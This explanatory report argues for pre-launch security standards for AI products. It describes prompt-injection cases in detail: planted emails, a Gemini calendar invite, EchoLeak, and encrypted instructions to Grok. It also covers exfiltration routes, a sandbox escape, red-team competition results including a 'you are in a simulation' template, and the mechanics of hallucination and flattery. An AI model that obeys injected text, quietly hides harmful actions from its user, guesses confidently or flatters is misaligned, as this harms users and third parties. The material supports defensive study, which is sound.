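# Exploitable, unreliable and misusable AI products, and the case for security standards before launch

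## What AI products are, how they fail, and what a launch standard is

An AI product is an AI model that a company offers for people to use, together with the interface, instructions, tools, data connections and safeguards around it. Examples include chatbots, search engines that answer in sentences, and programs that write code on request. Companies have repeatedly released such products with flaws that outsiders could exploit, output that users could not rely on, or functions that users could easily turn against other people.

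A launch standard, one proposed remedy, is a written set of security requirements that applies before the public can use a product, with a way to check whether the product meets them. Many buyers have no such check of their own. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 World Economic Forum report in which only 37 percent of organizations said they had a process for evaluating the security of AI tools before deploying them.

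### The parts of an email assistant

An assistant that reads a user's email and answers some of it is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue a text one small piece (a "token") at a time. The company that sells the assistant writes developer instructions, which come before every conversation and set out the assistant's job, its tone and what it should avoid. Tools are functions that the model can call. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) studies attacks on a simulated email assistant with five tools. Two read or search the inbox, and three send, reply to or forward messages. Tools like these make the assistant an agent, meaning an AI product that takes actions as well as answering. Data connections give it access to the inbox, perhaps a calendar, and often a memory of earlier sessions. Safeguards are measures meant to prevent harmful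 output or actions, such as training that makes the model refuse certain requests, a filter that scans text, or a permission limit that holds every outgoing message until the user confirms it.

Suppose the user asks which messages came in overnight. The software around the model combines the developer instructions, the conversation so far and the request into one long text. The model responds with a call to the inbox tool. The software fetches the messages and adds them to the text, and the model then writes a summary or makes another call, perhaps to the reply tool. Search products work in much the same way. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes a model that receives the user's prompt, the recent conversation, the developer instructions and the top search results together.

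Companies do train their models to rank instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists three sources of instructions (OpenAI, developers and users) and gives an order of authority for when they conflict. A stranger whose message arrives in the inbox is none of the three, but the model receives that message in the same stream of text as their instructions.

### Three ways the assistant can fail

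An AI product is exploitable if an outsider can make it act against its user or owner. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives an example involving the agent in the company's web browser. An attacker plants an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the planted email, follows its instructions, and sends a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI's own automated attacker found this exploit in testing, and the company then trained the agent to resist such attacks. The technique, called prompt injection, hides instructions in material an AI product reads so that it follows the attacker instead of the user. The attacker doesn't need a password, and *Trojan Hippo Bench* assumes one who controls only the sender line, subject and body of incoming emails.

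The same assistant may tell its user about a meeting on Thursday at three that appears in no email or calendar entry. An agent can compound the error by declining a real invitation to make room for the invented one. A product is unreliable if it is prone to such false output or wrong actions even when nobody is attacking it. Microsoft calls a statement "ungrounded" when the sources given to the model do not support it. In early evaluations of Bing, the company found signs that ungrounded statements were more common for some topics, including the precise dates of events, than for others.

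An AI product is misusable if it can help its own user harm other people. Suppose a user asks the assistant to write to a firm's accounts department in the name of a supplier, with new bank details for the next payment. If it writes a convincing letter, it has done what its user wanted and helped to defraud a third party. OpenAI (2025) treats such requests as a direct conflict between empowering the user and preventing harm in the published rules for its models' behavior. Under these rules, the model should obey the user except in specific categories that call for refusal or a safer answer. A user who gets around those exceptions has found a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should refuse.

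A safeguard that works against one kind of failure may not work against another. A confirmation step gives the user a chance to stop the resignation letter. It helps less with the invented meeting, because the user may not remember whether the meeting exists, and it doesn't prevent the fraud, because the fraudster is the user and will confirm.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines flaws and incidents broadly enough to cover all of this. A flaw is any set of conditions or behaviors that allows a violation of a policy, written or implied, on safety, security or other undesirable effects. An incident is a real event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation. The resignation letter in OpenAI's test therefore revealed a flaw but was not an incident. Safety engineers call conditions that may lead to an incident a "hazard", while security professionals call them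 a "vulnerability". Companies welcome reports of some kinds of flaws more than others. Many pay outsiders for reports through "bug bounty" programs, and *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of such policies at AI vendors, found that they commonly listed prompt injection and jailbreaks but covered harmful output and false answers less consistently.

### Why a flaw in a model differs from a software bug

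A programmer can fix an ordinary bug by correcting the faulty lines of code, then run the old attack again to check that it fails. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with a classic bug of this type. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field on a web page, and the database runs it. Programmers learned to pass such input separately from the command, so that the database cannot interpret it as an instruction. A language model has no comparable boundary, since it only predicts the next token from the text so far. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection.

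This is because a model's behavior is learned. No line of code makes the assistant obey a planted email, so the maker can't fix the problem by correcting one. The maker can train the model further on examples of the attack, which makes the bad behavior rarer but may also change other behavior, or build safeguards around the model.

Output also varies between runs. The software usually picks each token partly at random, using probabilities that the model computes, so the same email may fail nine times and succeed on the tenth. Testers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed under stated test conditions. A low rate can be misleading because attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

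The largest difficulty is that an attack's success can depend on its wording. *LongPIBench* (2026) measured prompt injection against models that were summarizing email. Five styles of attack succeeded against the older model GPT-4o in 0 to 3 percent of cases, while another, in which the planted text claimed authority, succeeded in 69 percent. A tester who had tried only the first five would have reported that the product was nearly secure.

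Tan, Li and Zhao (2026), in *AgentPhishing*, found a similar gap in newer models, using emails that relied on persuasion alone and contained no fake system commands. They first tested six agents on phishing emails (fraudulent messages that try to extract information or clicks) from public collections. The agents detected every one and complied with none. The researchers then had one AI model write new emails while another revised its writing instructions based on how the target agent reacted. They scored each agent from 0 to 1, where 1 is worst, with half the weight on missed phishing, three tenths on compliance and the rest on how accurately it told phishing from harmless mail. The score of Qwen3.7-Plus, a Chinese model, rose from 0.12 before the revisions to 0.95 after them. In an evaluation of nine agents, four detected fewer than 10 percent of the phishing emails and complied with more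 than 45 percent. Results on the public emails clearly did not predict results on the new ones, though Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash held up comparatively well against attacks adapted to them. The inboxes were simulated, and the researchers scored the actions and drafts that the agents chose, not messages actually sent.

Some flaws in AI products are ordinary bugs that don't depend on the model's behavior. For example, a malicious model file can run an attacker's code as soon as someone loads it, before the model produces any output. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) distinguishes these bugs from flaws in which the model's behavior is part of the attack. The paper tested how well 20 combinations of AI agent and model repaired both kinds, and the flaws involving the model's behavior were consistently harder and costlier to fix.

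This is an argument for a launch standard as well as against one. Nobody can promise that a model will ignore every hostile email, but the tools and permission limits around the model are ordinary code. If that code blocks all mail to unknown addresses, a cleverly worded email can't override it, and a tester can confirm this before launch.

### Guidelines, standards, evaluations, certificates and laws

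Suppose the rule is that an email assistant must not send messages in response to instructions in a stranger's email. As a guideline, the rule is advice that developers may ignore, and nobody checks whether they follow it. David C relays a simple version of this advice, that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person.

A standard has to be more exact. Gekker and colleagues argue that it must specify which components need protection, against which threats, and what counts as adequate protection for each. They want requirements that an auditor can measure, and reject phrases like "adequately protect". (Several of them work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could expand the company's market.) For the email assistant, a standard might require the sending tool to stay locked until the user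 confirms, and the attack success rate to stay below a stated figure on a stated set of tests.

That figure comes from an evaluation. Pre-release evaluation is testing before the public can use the product, and it often includes red teaming, in which testers attack the product as an adversary would. A rate of 4 percent is neither a pass nor a fail until somebody sets a threshold. In a conformity assessment, the maker or an outside body establishes that a product meets a standard, and a certificate records the result. Only a law can require a company to go through these steps and penalize it if it does not.

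A certificate describes the version that the assessor saw. During the Bing preview, Microsoft was changing the product daily.

### What counts as a launch

Companies release AI products in several ways. In a limited preview, they admit a restricted group, often from a waiting list. In a staged release, they widen access in steps and can stop at each one. A general release opens the product to anyone who wants it. In all three, the model stays on the company's computers, so the company can change it or switch it off overnight. A company can also release a model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone can download the weights of such an open-weight model, so its maker cannot recall every copy or fix a mistake in all of them.

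A "limited" preview can also reach many people. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* says that Bing had testers in more than 169 countries in the first week of its preview, and their number soon reached a million. A standard that applied only at general release would have come too late for Bing's best-known failure.

### Tay and Sydney

On March 23, 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot designed to talk like a 19-year-old American, on Twitter. A similar Microsoft chatbot in China, Xiaoice, had by then held more than 40 million conversations, apparently without a major incident. Tay was supposed to learn from the people it talked to, and some of them fed it racist and sexist messages. Many of its worst posts repeated what users had told it to say, though it also denied the Holocaust in reply to a plain question. Microsoft withdrew it after 16 hours and more than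 96,000 posts, blaming a coordinated attack that had exploited a vulnerability. The company apologized and promised to bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. A week later it accidentally put the bot back online during testing, then withdrew it for good. Microsoft released a successor, Zo, that December. The company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that Tay had greatly influenced its approach to AI.

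Seven years later Microsoft was more careful. Before it opened the preview of its new Bing search engine on February 7, 2023, it tested the underlying model with OpenAI, which made the model, and put the product through numerous rounds of red teaming. The chatbot, code-named Sydney, still went wrong within days. It compared an Associated Press reporter, Matt O'Brien, to Hitler, and told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him and that he did not love his wife. O'Brien wrote in *Is Bing too belligerent?* that Microsoft had warned that the product would get some facts wrong, but that nobody expected it to be so belligerent.

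Microsoft traced the trouble to sessions of 15 or more questions, which could confuse the model or lead it to adopt a user's tone. Ten days after the launch, it limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 per day. Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* that most people found their answer within five exchanges and only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages. The company also changed the developer instructions so that the chatbot would end a conversation rather than argue. Many users were furious at the restrictions and called the product useless. Microsoft soon announced a cap of six exchanges per conversation, along with a choice of tones for the chat, and later raised the cap to 30.

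Whether Microsoft could have known is disputed. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told NPR that a laboratory can find only so much and that some problems appear only with customers. In the same story, WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan granted that a company that tries to anticipate every interaction may lose to its competitors, but he still called this release irresponsible. The facts support Narayanan on at least one point, since asking a chatbot fifteen questions in a row is not unusual, and users of a test version had complained about its behavior on Microsoft's own support forum in late 2022.

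A requirement to test against hostile users would probably have caught Tay's weakness, since the simplest trick took no skill, and it would have delayed the launch only briefly. Microsoft had already red-teamed Sydney, so a rule that required only red teaming would not have stopped its release. A rule that required testing long conversations might have, but somebody would first have had to think of testing them, and the cap on conversation length that followed took away something people liked. For later and more capable products, the question is also which failures a requirement before launch could have prevented, and with what drawbacks.

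## How outsiders exploit AI products

Outsiders usually attack AI products through prompt injection, which means planting instructions where the product will read them, such as in an email, a web page or the description of a calendar event. They also get in through ordinary bugs in the software around the model.

### The Gemini calendar invitation

Google launched its assistant Gemini in March 2023, under the name Bard, and later connected it to users' calendars. In January 2026 the security company Miggo showed how a stranger could use it to read someone's private meetings. According to The Hacker News, the attacker sends the target a calendar invitation with plain-language instructions in its description. Nothing happens until the user asks Gemini whether there are any meetings on Tuesday. To answer, Gemini fetches the user's events, including the attacker's description, which it receives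 in the same stream of text as the user's question. Gemini then follows the attacker's instructions. It summarizes the user's meetings for a particular day, writes the summary into a new event, and gives the user a harmless answer. In many companies' calendars the attacker could see the new event and read the summary.

Prompt injections that steal data generally work by getting the model to read untrusted text alongside legitimate instructions and then use a tool that sends the data out. They are hard to spot because each step is a normal use of the product. Strangers often send invitations, and a calendar assistant has to look up and create events. Google Calendar's privacy controls did not help because Gemini was acting with the user's permissions. The user did not click on anything suspicious, and Gemini's answer looked normal.

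Google already knew about this kind of attack. In August 2025, researchers showed that instructions in calendar invitations or emails could make Gemini expose a user's emails and location and control devices in the user's home. Google responded with mitigations, according to OECD's *Google Gemini AI Exploited via Calendar Invite Prompt Injection* (2025). It also ran a separate model to detect malicious prompts. Miggo still bypassed Gemini's defenses with plain sentences in a calendar invitation, as Çıtak reports in *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites* (2026). Google had fixed the new flaw by January 19, 2026, when Miggo published it.

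### EchoLeak and Grok

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that Microsoft has sold to companies since November 2023. An attacker could email hidden instructions to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot for something such as a morning briefing, it could read the email and send out sensitive documents without the employee clicking anything, as Collard explains in *Beware the poisoned prompt*. Researchers at Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in May and disclosed it in June. In August 2026, other researchers got Copilot to leak a password from a user's inbox, according to Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026).

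That story was mainly about Grok, the assistant that xAI launched in November 2023. The security company Adversa AI prepared a web page containing encrypted instructions. When a user asked Grok to summarize the page, Grok decrypted the instructions with its own code tool and treated the result as trustworthy. It then opened an outside web address containing the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and prompts from the conversation, as Gridinsoft's *Grok Cryptographic Context Injection Could Leak Chat History* explains. Opening the address was enough to leak the data, because whoever runs a web server can see the addresses that visitors request.

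Adversa reported the flaw on June 3, 2026. Cyber Security News reports that xAI acknowledged the message but gave no date for a fix and did not answer follow-ups on August 4 and 10. The attack still worked on August 19. It had succeeded in roughly 40 percent of about 20 attempts since June, and the failures came from decryption errors, not from any safeguard. Adversa withheld the full details because xAI had not acted, according to Malwarebytes. In 2024 a researcher had told xAI about a similar leak and then about a way around the company's apparent fix, but xAI closed the ticket and said the flaw had no practical impact, according to Embrace the Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*.

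Nobody has reported criminal use of the Grok attack, and most published prompt injections are researchers' demonstrations. That may change. Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for injecting instructions into AI agents.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

These thefts are possible when one agent can reach private data, reads untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Gemini had all three properties in the calendar case, since it could see the user's meetings, read a stranger's invitation, and create an event that the stranger could see. Meta turned the idea into a rule for developers, the "Agents Rule of Two". As Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most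 agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) summarizes it, an agent may have two of the properties without human approval, but needs a person to approve its actions if it has all three.

Removing any one of the properties prevents the theft but makes the product less useful. An assistant without access to the calendar can't leak the user's meetings, but it also can't tell the user what is on for Tuesday. Developers can reduce this loss by separating tasks, so that an agent searching the web for a hotel has no access to the inbox. This separation doesn't work when the user wants the same agent to check the booking against an email.

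Untrusted content is harder to give up, because reading messages from strangers is much of what an email assistant is for. The assistant could read only messages from approved senders, but then it would miss the first message from a new customer. An attacker who had taken over an approved sender's account would still be able to reach it.

The remaining defense is to block every route by which stolen data can leave, but it is hard to find them all. The security company Praetorian, quoted in The Hacker News, warns that any field, log, database entry or file that a model can write to may become such a route. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison describes one that ChatGPT had in 2025. ChatGPT loaded images only from approved web domains, because an image's address can carry stolen data, but one of those domains belonged to a cloud service where anyone could rent storage and log the requests that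 arrived.

Ariel Fogel, a security researcher quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, considers the rule helpful but says research has already shown attacks that work with only two of the properties. An attacker who wants to do damage, for example by getting an assistant to delete its user's messages, doesn't need to get any data out.

### Closing the exit in ChatGPT

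Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in ChatGPT, limits the network requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI made it available to enterprise customers on February 13, 2026, and began extending it to personal accounts on June 4, according to the company's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026).

Users lose many features when they turn the setting on. ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so search results may be outdated or missing. It can't download files, carry out long research tasks or act as an agent. On personal accounts, it also can't query connected apps live or change anything in them, which disables the shopping and personal finance features. The setting only blocks the last step of an attack, when data leaves. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* (2026) adds that injected instructions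 can still reach the model and make its answers wrong.

Willison (2026) likes the design because it uses fixed rules, not an AI model, to decide which requests may go out. He also concludes that ChatGPT in its default settings does not robustly protect against a determined attacker. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote that the mode is not meant for everyone and that the trade-off is worthwhile for people at elevated risk.

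ChatGPT can show a preview of a web page it has written. OpenAI ran these previews in a sandbox, a restricted area that keeps a page's code away from the rest of the application, but the security company Check Point found a way out. The sandbox had permission to open pop-up windows, which ran outside its restrictions. An attack could start from a malicious prompt, a shared chat or a customized version of ChatGPT, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*. In the older desktop application, it could send the user's messages to the attacker without the user clicking anything. OpenAI removed the permissions on September 18, as Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations* reports, and the flaw became public in early November.

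### Ordinary software flaws

The pop-up was an ordinary web bug that OpenAI could fix by changing two permissions. AI products have many flaws like this.

Some security flaws are very simple. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found that the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose chatbot had just become famous, had left one of its databases open to the internet without a password. The database contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek secured it after Wiz got in touch.

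Other flaws lie deeper in the product. ChatGPT can run code in an environment that OpenAI meant to isolate from the internet. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes how a single malicious prompt could leak a user's messages and uploaded files through an outside connection that OpenAI had overlooked. The bug also bypassed a safeguard in the model. The model operated as if the environment could not send data out, so it did not ask the user to confirm the transfer (The Hacker News, 2026). OpenAI fixed the flaw on February 20, 2026, a week after it introduced Lockdown Mode.

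Check Point later found a hidden channel between the code environments of different ChatGPT accounts, which ran through a shared internal service. In its demonstration, an attacker's session used the channel to make a victim's ChatGPT fetch information from the victim's Gmail and pass it on, while the victim's conversation looked normal. InfoCom's *Έρευνα της Check Point αποκαλύπτει κρυφό κανάλι στο ChatGPT* (2026) lists Google Drive, Microsoft Teams and GitHub among the other services the method could have reached, depending on the user's permissions.

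Add-ons to AI products can contain security flaws, and some are malicious. Many AI products connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for such connections. Help Net Security describes a flaw in widely used MCP software, CVE-2025-6514, that let attackers run their code and was rated 9.6 out of 10 for severity. It also describes an MCP add-on named postmark-mcp, whose publisher released fifteen clean versions before adding one line of code that sent users' data away. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that became popular in January 2026, runs by default on the user's computer with the user's access. In early February, the security company Koi examined 2,857 add-ons in OpenClaw's public marketplace and found that 341 were malicious.

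Practices much older than chatbots could have prevented most of these flaws. Engineers have long known to put passwords on databases and to keep each customer's data separate. They also know to grant a sandbox only the permissions it needs, though the pop-up flaw was subtle enough that a careful team might have missed it. A check before launch could cover all of this without any progress in AI research.

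The malicious add-ons are a harder problem, because a buyer who inspected any of the first fifteen versions of postmark-mcp would have found nothing wrong. The known remedy is to install only versions that someone has inspected, and to inspect each update before accepting it. This takes a lot of time when software changes often. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, surveyed 53 agent projects and found that seven shipped updates at least daily.

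### Two public competitions

Prompt injection has no list of known remedies, so it matters how often these attacks work. The best public evidence comes from competitions run by the security company Gray Swan, in which people attack AI agents for prize money. Government institutes and AI companies sponsor the competitions.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition, held from March 8 to April 6, 2025, in which almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models. The 44 scenarios gave each agent a job, simulated tools and a policy, and the attackers tried to make the agent break the policy, for instance by disclosing another patient's medical records. They made 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, and all 22 models failed repeatedly.

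Some attackers wrote to the agent directly, as a user attempting a jailbreak would. Others planted instructions in material the agent read. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7 percent of sessions and planted instructions in 27.1 percent. When the goal was a forbidden action, rather than forbidden words or disclosures, direct attacks succeeded in 4.2 percent of sessions and planted instructions in 36.8 percent. Attackers could try more than once per session, and only about 3.4 percent of all attempts succeeded.

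The organizers then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that had not taken part. Models broke policy in 20 to 60 percent of scenarios after one attempt at each, and most did so in close to 100 percent after ten attempts.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) describes a later competition that dealt only with planted instructions and set a harder task. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and then gave its user no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker, who controls the text of a marketing email, has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

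The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. All the models were vulnerable, but to very different degrees. Attacks succeeded in 0.5 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers did not know which model they were facing. A model's general ability was only weakly correlated with its resistance, and not to a statistically significant degree. The company that trained the model seemed to matter more.

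Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as an upper bound because the attackers could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages a real attacker usually lacks. But the rates average over all attempts, including weak ones. When the organizers replayed attacks that had already succeeded against a Claude or GPT model, at least half worked on that model again. The 0.5 percent for Opus 4.5 therefore mostly reflects how hard it was to find a working attack, and someone who already has one can expect to succeed much more often.

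Attacks that broke Opus 4.5 also succeeded against the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time. One participant's template, which told the agent it was inside a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

### Later rounds and automated attackers

Gray Swan held further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and then in April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It has also started a three-week contest against agents as companies sell them.

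Newer models do much better against human attackers. In July 2026, the security writer Bruce Schneier published test results for several of them in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 percent of the time with one attempt and 2.0 percent within 15 attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 3.1 and 20.0 percent. By the fall, attacks carried over from Gray Swan's competition succeeded less than 1 percent of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

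In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether prompt injection was nearly solved. They replaced the human attackers with AI and built 100 simulated scenarios. In each, the user wanted one thing, such as a tutoring session, and the attacker wanted an unrelated call to another tool, such as one that logs blood pressure. The actions were deliberately harmless, so that a model had to ignore instructions that did not come from its user rather than just recognize danger.

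Sixteen attacking agents worked in pairs on each scenario, with up to 320 tries in total. They proposed injections, saw how the target responded, shared notes and looked up the best attempts so far. When the attackers ran on Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest model tested, a target running on the same model resisted every attempt in 66 of the 100 scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 10, and three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, did so in one each.

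The attacker's strength made a large difference. Argon resisted in every scenario for the first 150 tries when the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked it, but in only 87 scenarios when the attacker was Argon itself. The stronger attacker was better at making the unwanted tool call look like a necessary step in the user's task. Google's filters and other defenses outside the model were off for these tests, so a finished product might do better.

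### What repeated attempts add up to

If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With the 0.5 percent success rate against Claude Opus 4.5, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 percent. With the 8.5 percent rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it is 99.99 percent in 100 attempts and already exceeds 50 percent in eight.

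Measured results differ from this formula, sometimes by a lot. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for strong attacks on that model after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, which can be compared with Schneier's figures.

| Model and source | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
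| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Schneier) | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Schneier) | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula's estimate is too high in every row, probably because some scenarios are much easier to break than others. Suppose that half of them never break and the other half break with a probability of 10 percent per attempt. The average success rate for a single attempt is then 5 percent, from which the formula predicts success in over 99 percent of scenarios after 100 attempts. The true figure is 50 percent, because half of the scenarios never break.

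An attacker who sees why one attempt failed can write a better one, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed than earlier ones. There is a hint of this in the results of Kurakin and colleagues. The attackers running on Argon broke 13 of the 100 scenarios against Argon within 150 tries. At a constant rate, they would have broken about 26 within 320 tries, but they broke 34. With so few scenarios, some of that gap may be chance.

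The formula is more misleading when an attacker sends one email to 100 people who use the same assistant, because the attempts aren't independent. If the wording works on one person's assistant, it will probably work on many of the others, and if it doesn't, it may fail on nearly all of them.

### What the defenses leave open

Until 2025, researchers mostly tested defenses against fixed lists of attacks, which made the defenses look better than they were. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) let the attacker adapt to each defense. Kurakin and colleagues write that the attacks' success rate against twelve defenses rose from nearly zero to over 90 percent.

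Training the model to ignore planted instructions is the most general defense, because it works wherever the text comes from and has no downside for the user. It has made attacks less likely to succeed. In figures Schneier published, an attacker's chance of success within 15 attempts fell from 5.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0 percent against Opus 5. But the training covers only the kinds of attack its developers thought of, and a large collection of attacks can consist of the same attack repeated many times. Zorz reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. Training has not yet brought the success rate to zero against a strong attacker.

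Filters scan incoming text for injections or outgoing text for signs of a leak. A company can add one to a finished product and update it without retraining the main model. The Gemini invitation got past a filter because its sentences looked ordinary. In the Grok attack, a filter that scanned the web page would have found only encrypted text. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface, attackers had succeeded by the 200th attempt 78.6 percent of the time without added safeguards and 57.1 percent of the time with them. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts without added safeguards.

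Because a model will sometimes obey an attacker, permission limits restrict what it can then do. Examples include Lockdown Mode and the confirmation step on an email assistant's sending tool. Developers have to anticipate how an attacker will use whatever remains allowed. The coding tool Cursor let its agent run certain harmless commands without asking the user. Attackers could first tamper with the settings those commands relied on, so that an approved command ran the attacker's code. Help Net Security notes that the list of approved commands made this attack easier. Asking a person each time is safer, but it makes an agent less useful, and it fails if an attacker can bypass the question. The Hacker News mentions a malicious add-on for Claude Code that did so and then stole the user's files.

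The most ambitious approach separates trusted from untrusted data in the design of the agent. Kurakin and colleagues name two such designs, CaMeL and FIDES. In CaMeL, one model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, extracts facts from the untrusted material. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks actions that a written policy forbids for data from that source. In the calendar case, the program would fetch Tuesday's events and summarize them. It would contain no step that creates an event, so text in the invitation could not make the agent create one.

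This stops planted text from determining the agent's actions, but the text can still corrupt the answer. The invitation could contain a false account of Tuesday's meetings, and the second model might repeat it. Somebody also has to write the policies. Some requests don't fit the design. For example, a user who says "do what my landlord's email asks" has made the email a source of instructions. The defense also makes the agent less useful. When Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, who developed CaMeL, tested it on a standard set of agent tasks, it completed 77 percent of them, compared with 84 percent for an agent with no defense.

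## How false answers and wrong actions reach users

AI products give false answers and take wrong actions even when nobody is attacking them. Most false answers occur because a model guesses or a search product retrieves bad sources. Wrong actions occur when agents misread their instructions or go beyond them.

### Why models guess

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to two stages of training.

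In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict text. It learns spelling easily because the same patterns recur millions of times. But nothing about a person's name predicts their birthday, so a model that has seen the date only once will tend to produce a plausible wrong one. By the paper's estimate, if 20 percent of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model that has finished only this stage will get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

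In the second stage, companies refine the model and grade it on tests, most of which reward guessing. A typical test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model's best guess on each of 100 questions has a 20 percent chance of being right. If it guesses every time, it will score about 20 and give about 80 false answers, but a company choosing by score would still pick it over a model that answers "I don't know" every time and scores 0.

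In a talk of the same name, Santosh Vempala (2025), a co-author of the paper, proposed subtracting points for errors. With a one-point penalty, the guesser in the example scores 20 − 80 = −60. More generally, if a wrong answer loses k points and the model is right with probability p, guessing raises the expected score only when p − k(1 − p) is above zero, which means p must exceed k/(1 + k). Guessing is therefore worthwhile above 50 percent confidence when the penalty is one point, and above 75 percent when it is three points.

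OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent incorrectly, and almost never declined to answer. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent incorrectly, and declined the rest. A ranking by correct answers would put the older model first, even though it made nearly three times as many errors.

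Companies also train models on people's ratings of answers, which adds to the problem. Raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). They also like answers that agree with them, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its model GPT-4o too flattering.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. The proof doesn't establish how common the errors must be, and OpenAI points out that a model can avoid a false statement by declining to answer. There is also evidence that larger models can estimate fairly well whether their answers are right, at least on multiple-choice questions. Companies could therefore eliminate many false answers now, but their products would have to answer "I don't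 know" much more often.

### Bad sources

Search products reduce guessing by giving the model documents to answer from. This helps only if the documents are sound and the model reports them correctly.

In May 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews, short AI-written answers above its search results, to all US users. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of answers that recommended putting glue in pizza sauce and eating at least one small rock a day. The glue advice came from an old joke on the forum Reddit. The rock advice came from an article in the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, which a geology software company had reposted on its website. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, explained that hardly anyone had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, so there was little serious material for the system to find. Google then restricted the use of satire and forum posts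 in AI Overviews. In the rock example, the model repeated a page that the search system should not have given it, rather than inventing the advice.

A model can give false answers even when it has good sources, because it can misreport them. Legal research tools that retrieve real documents hallucinated 17 to 33 percent of the time, according to a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

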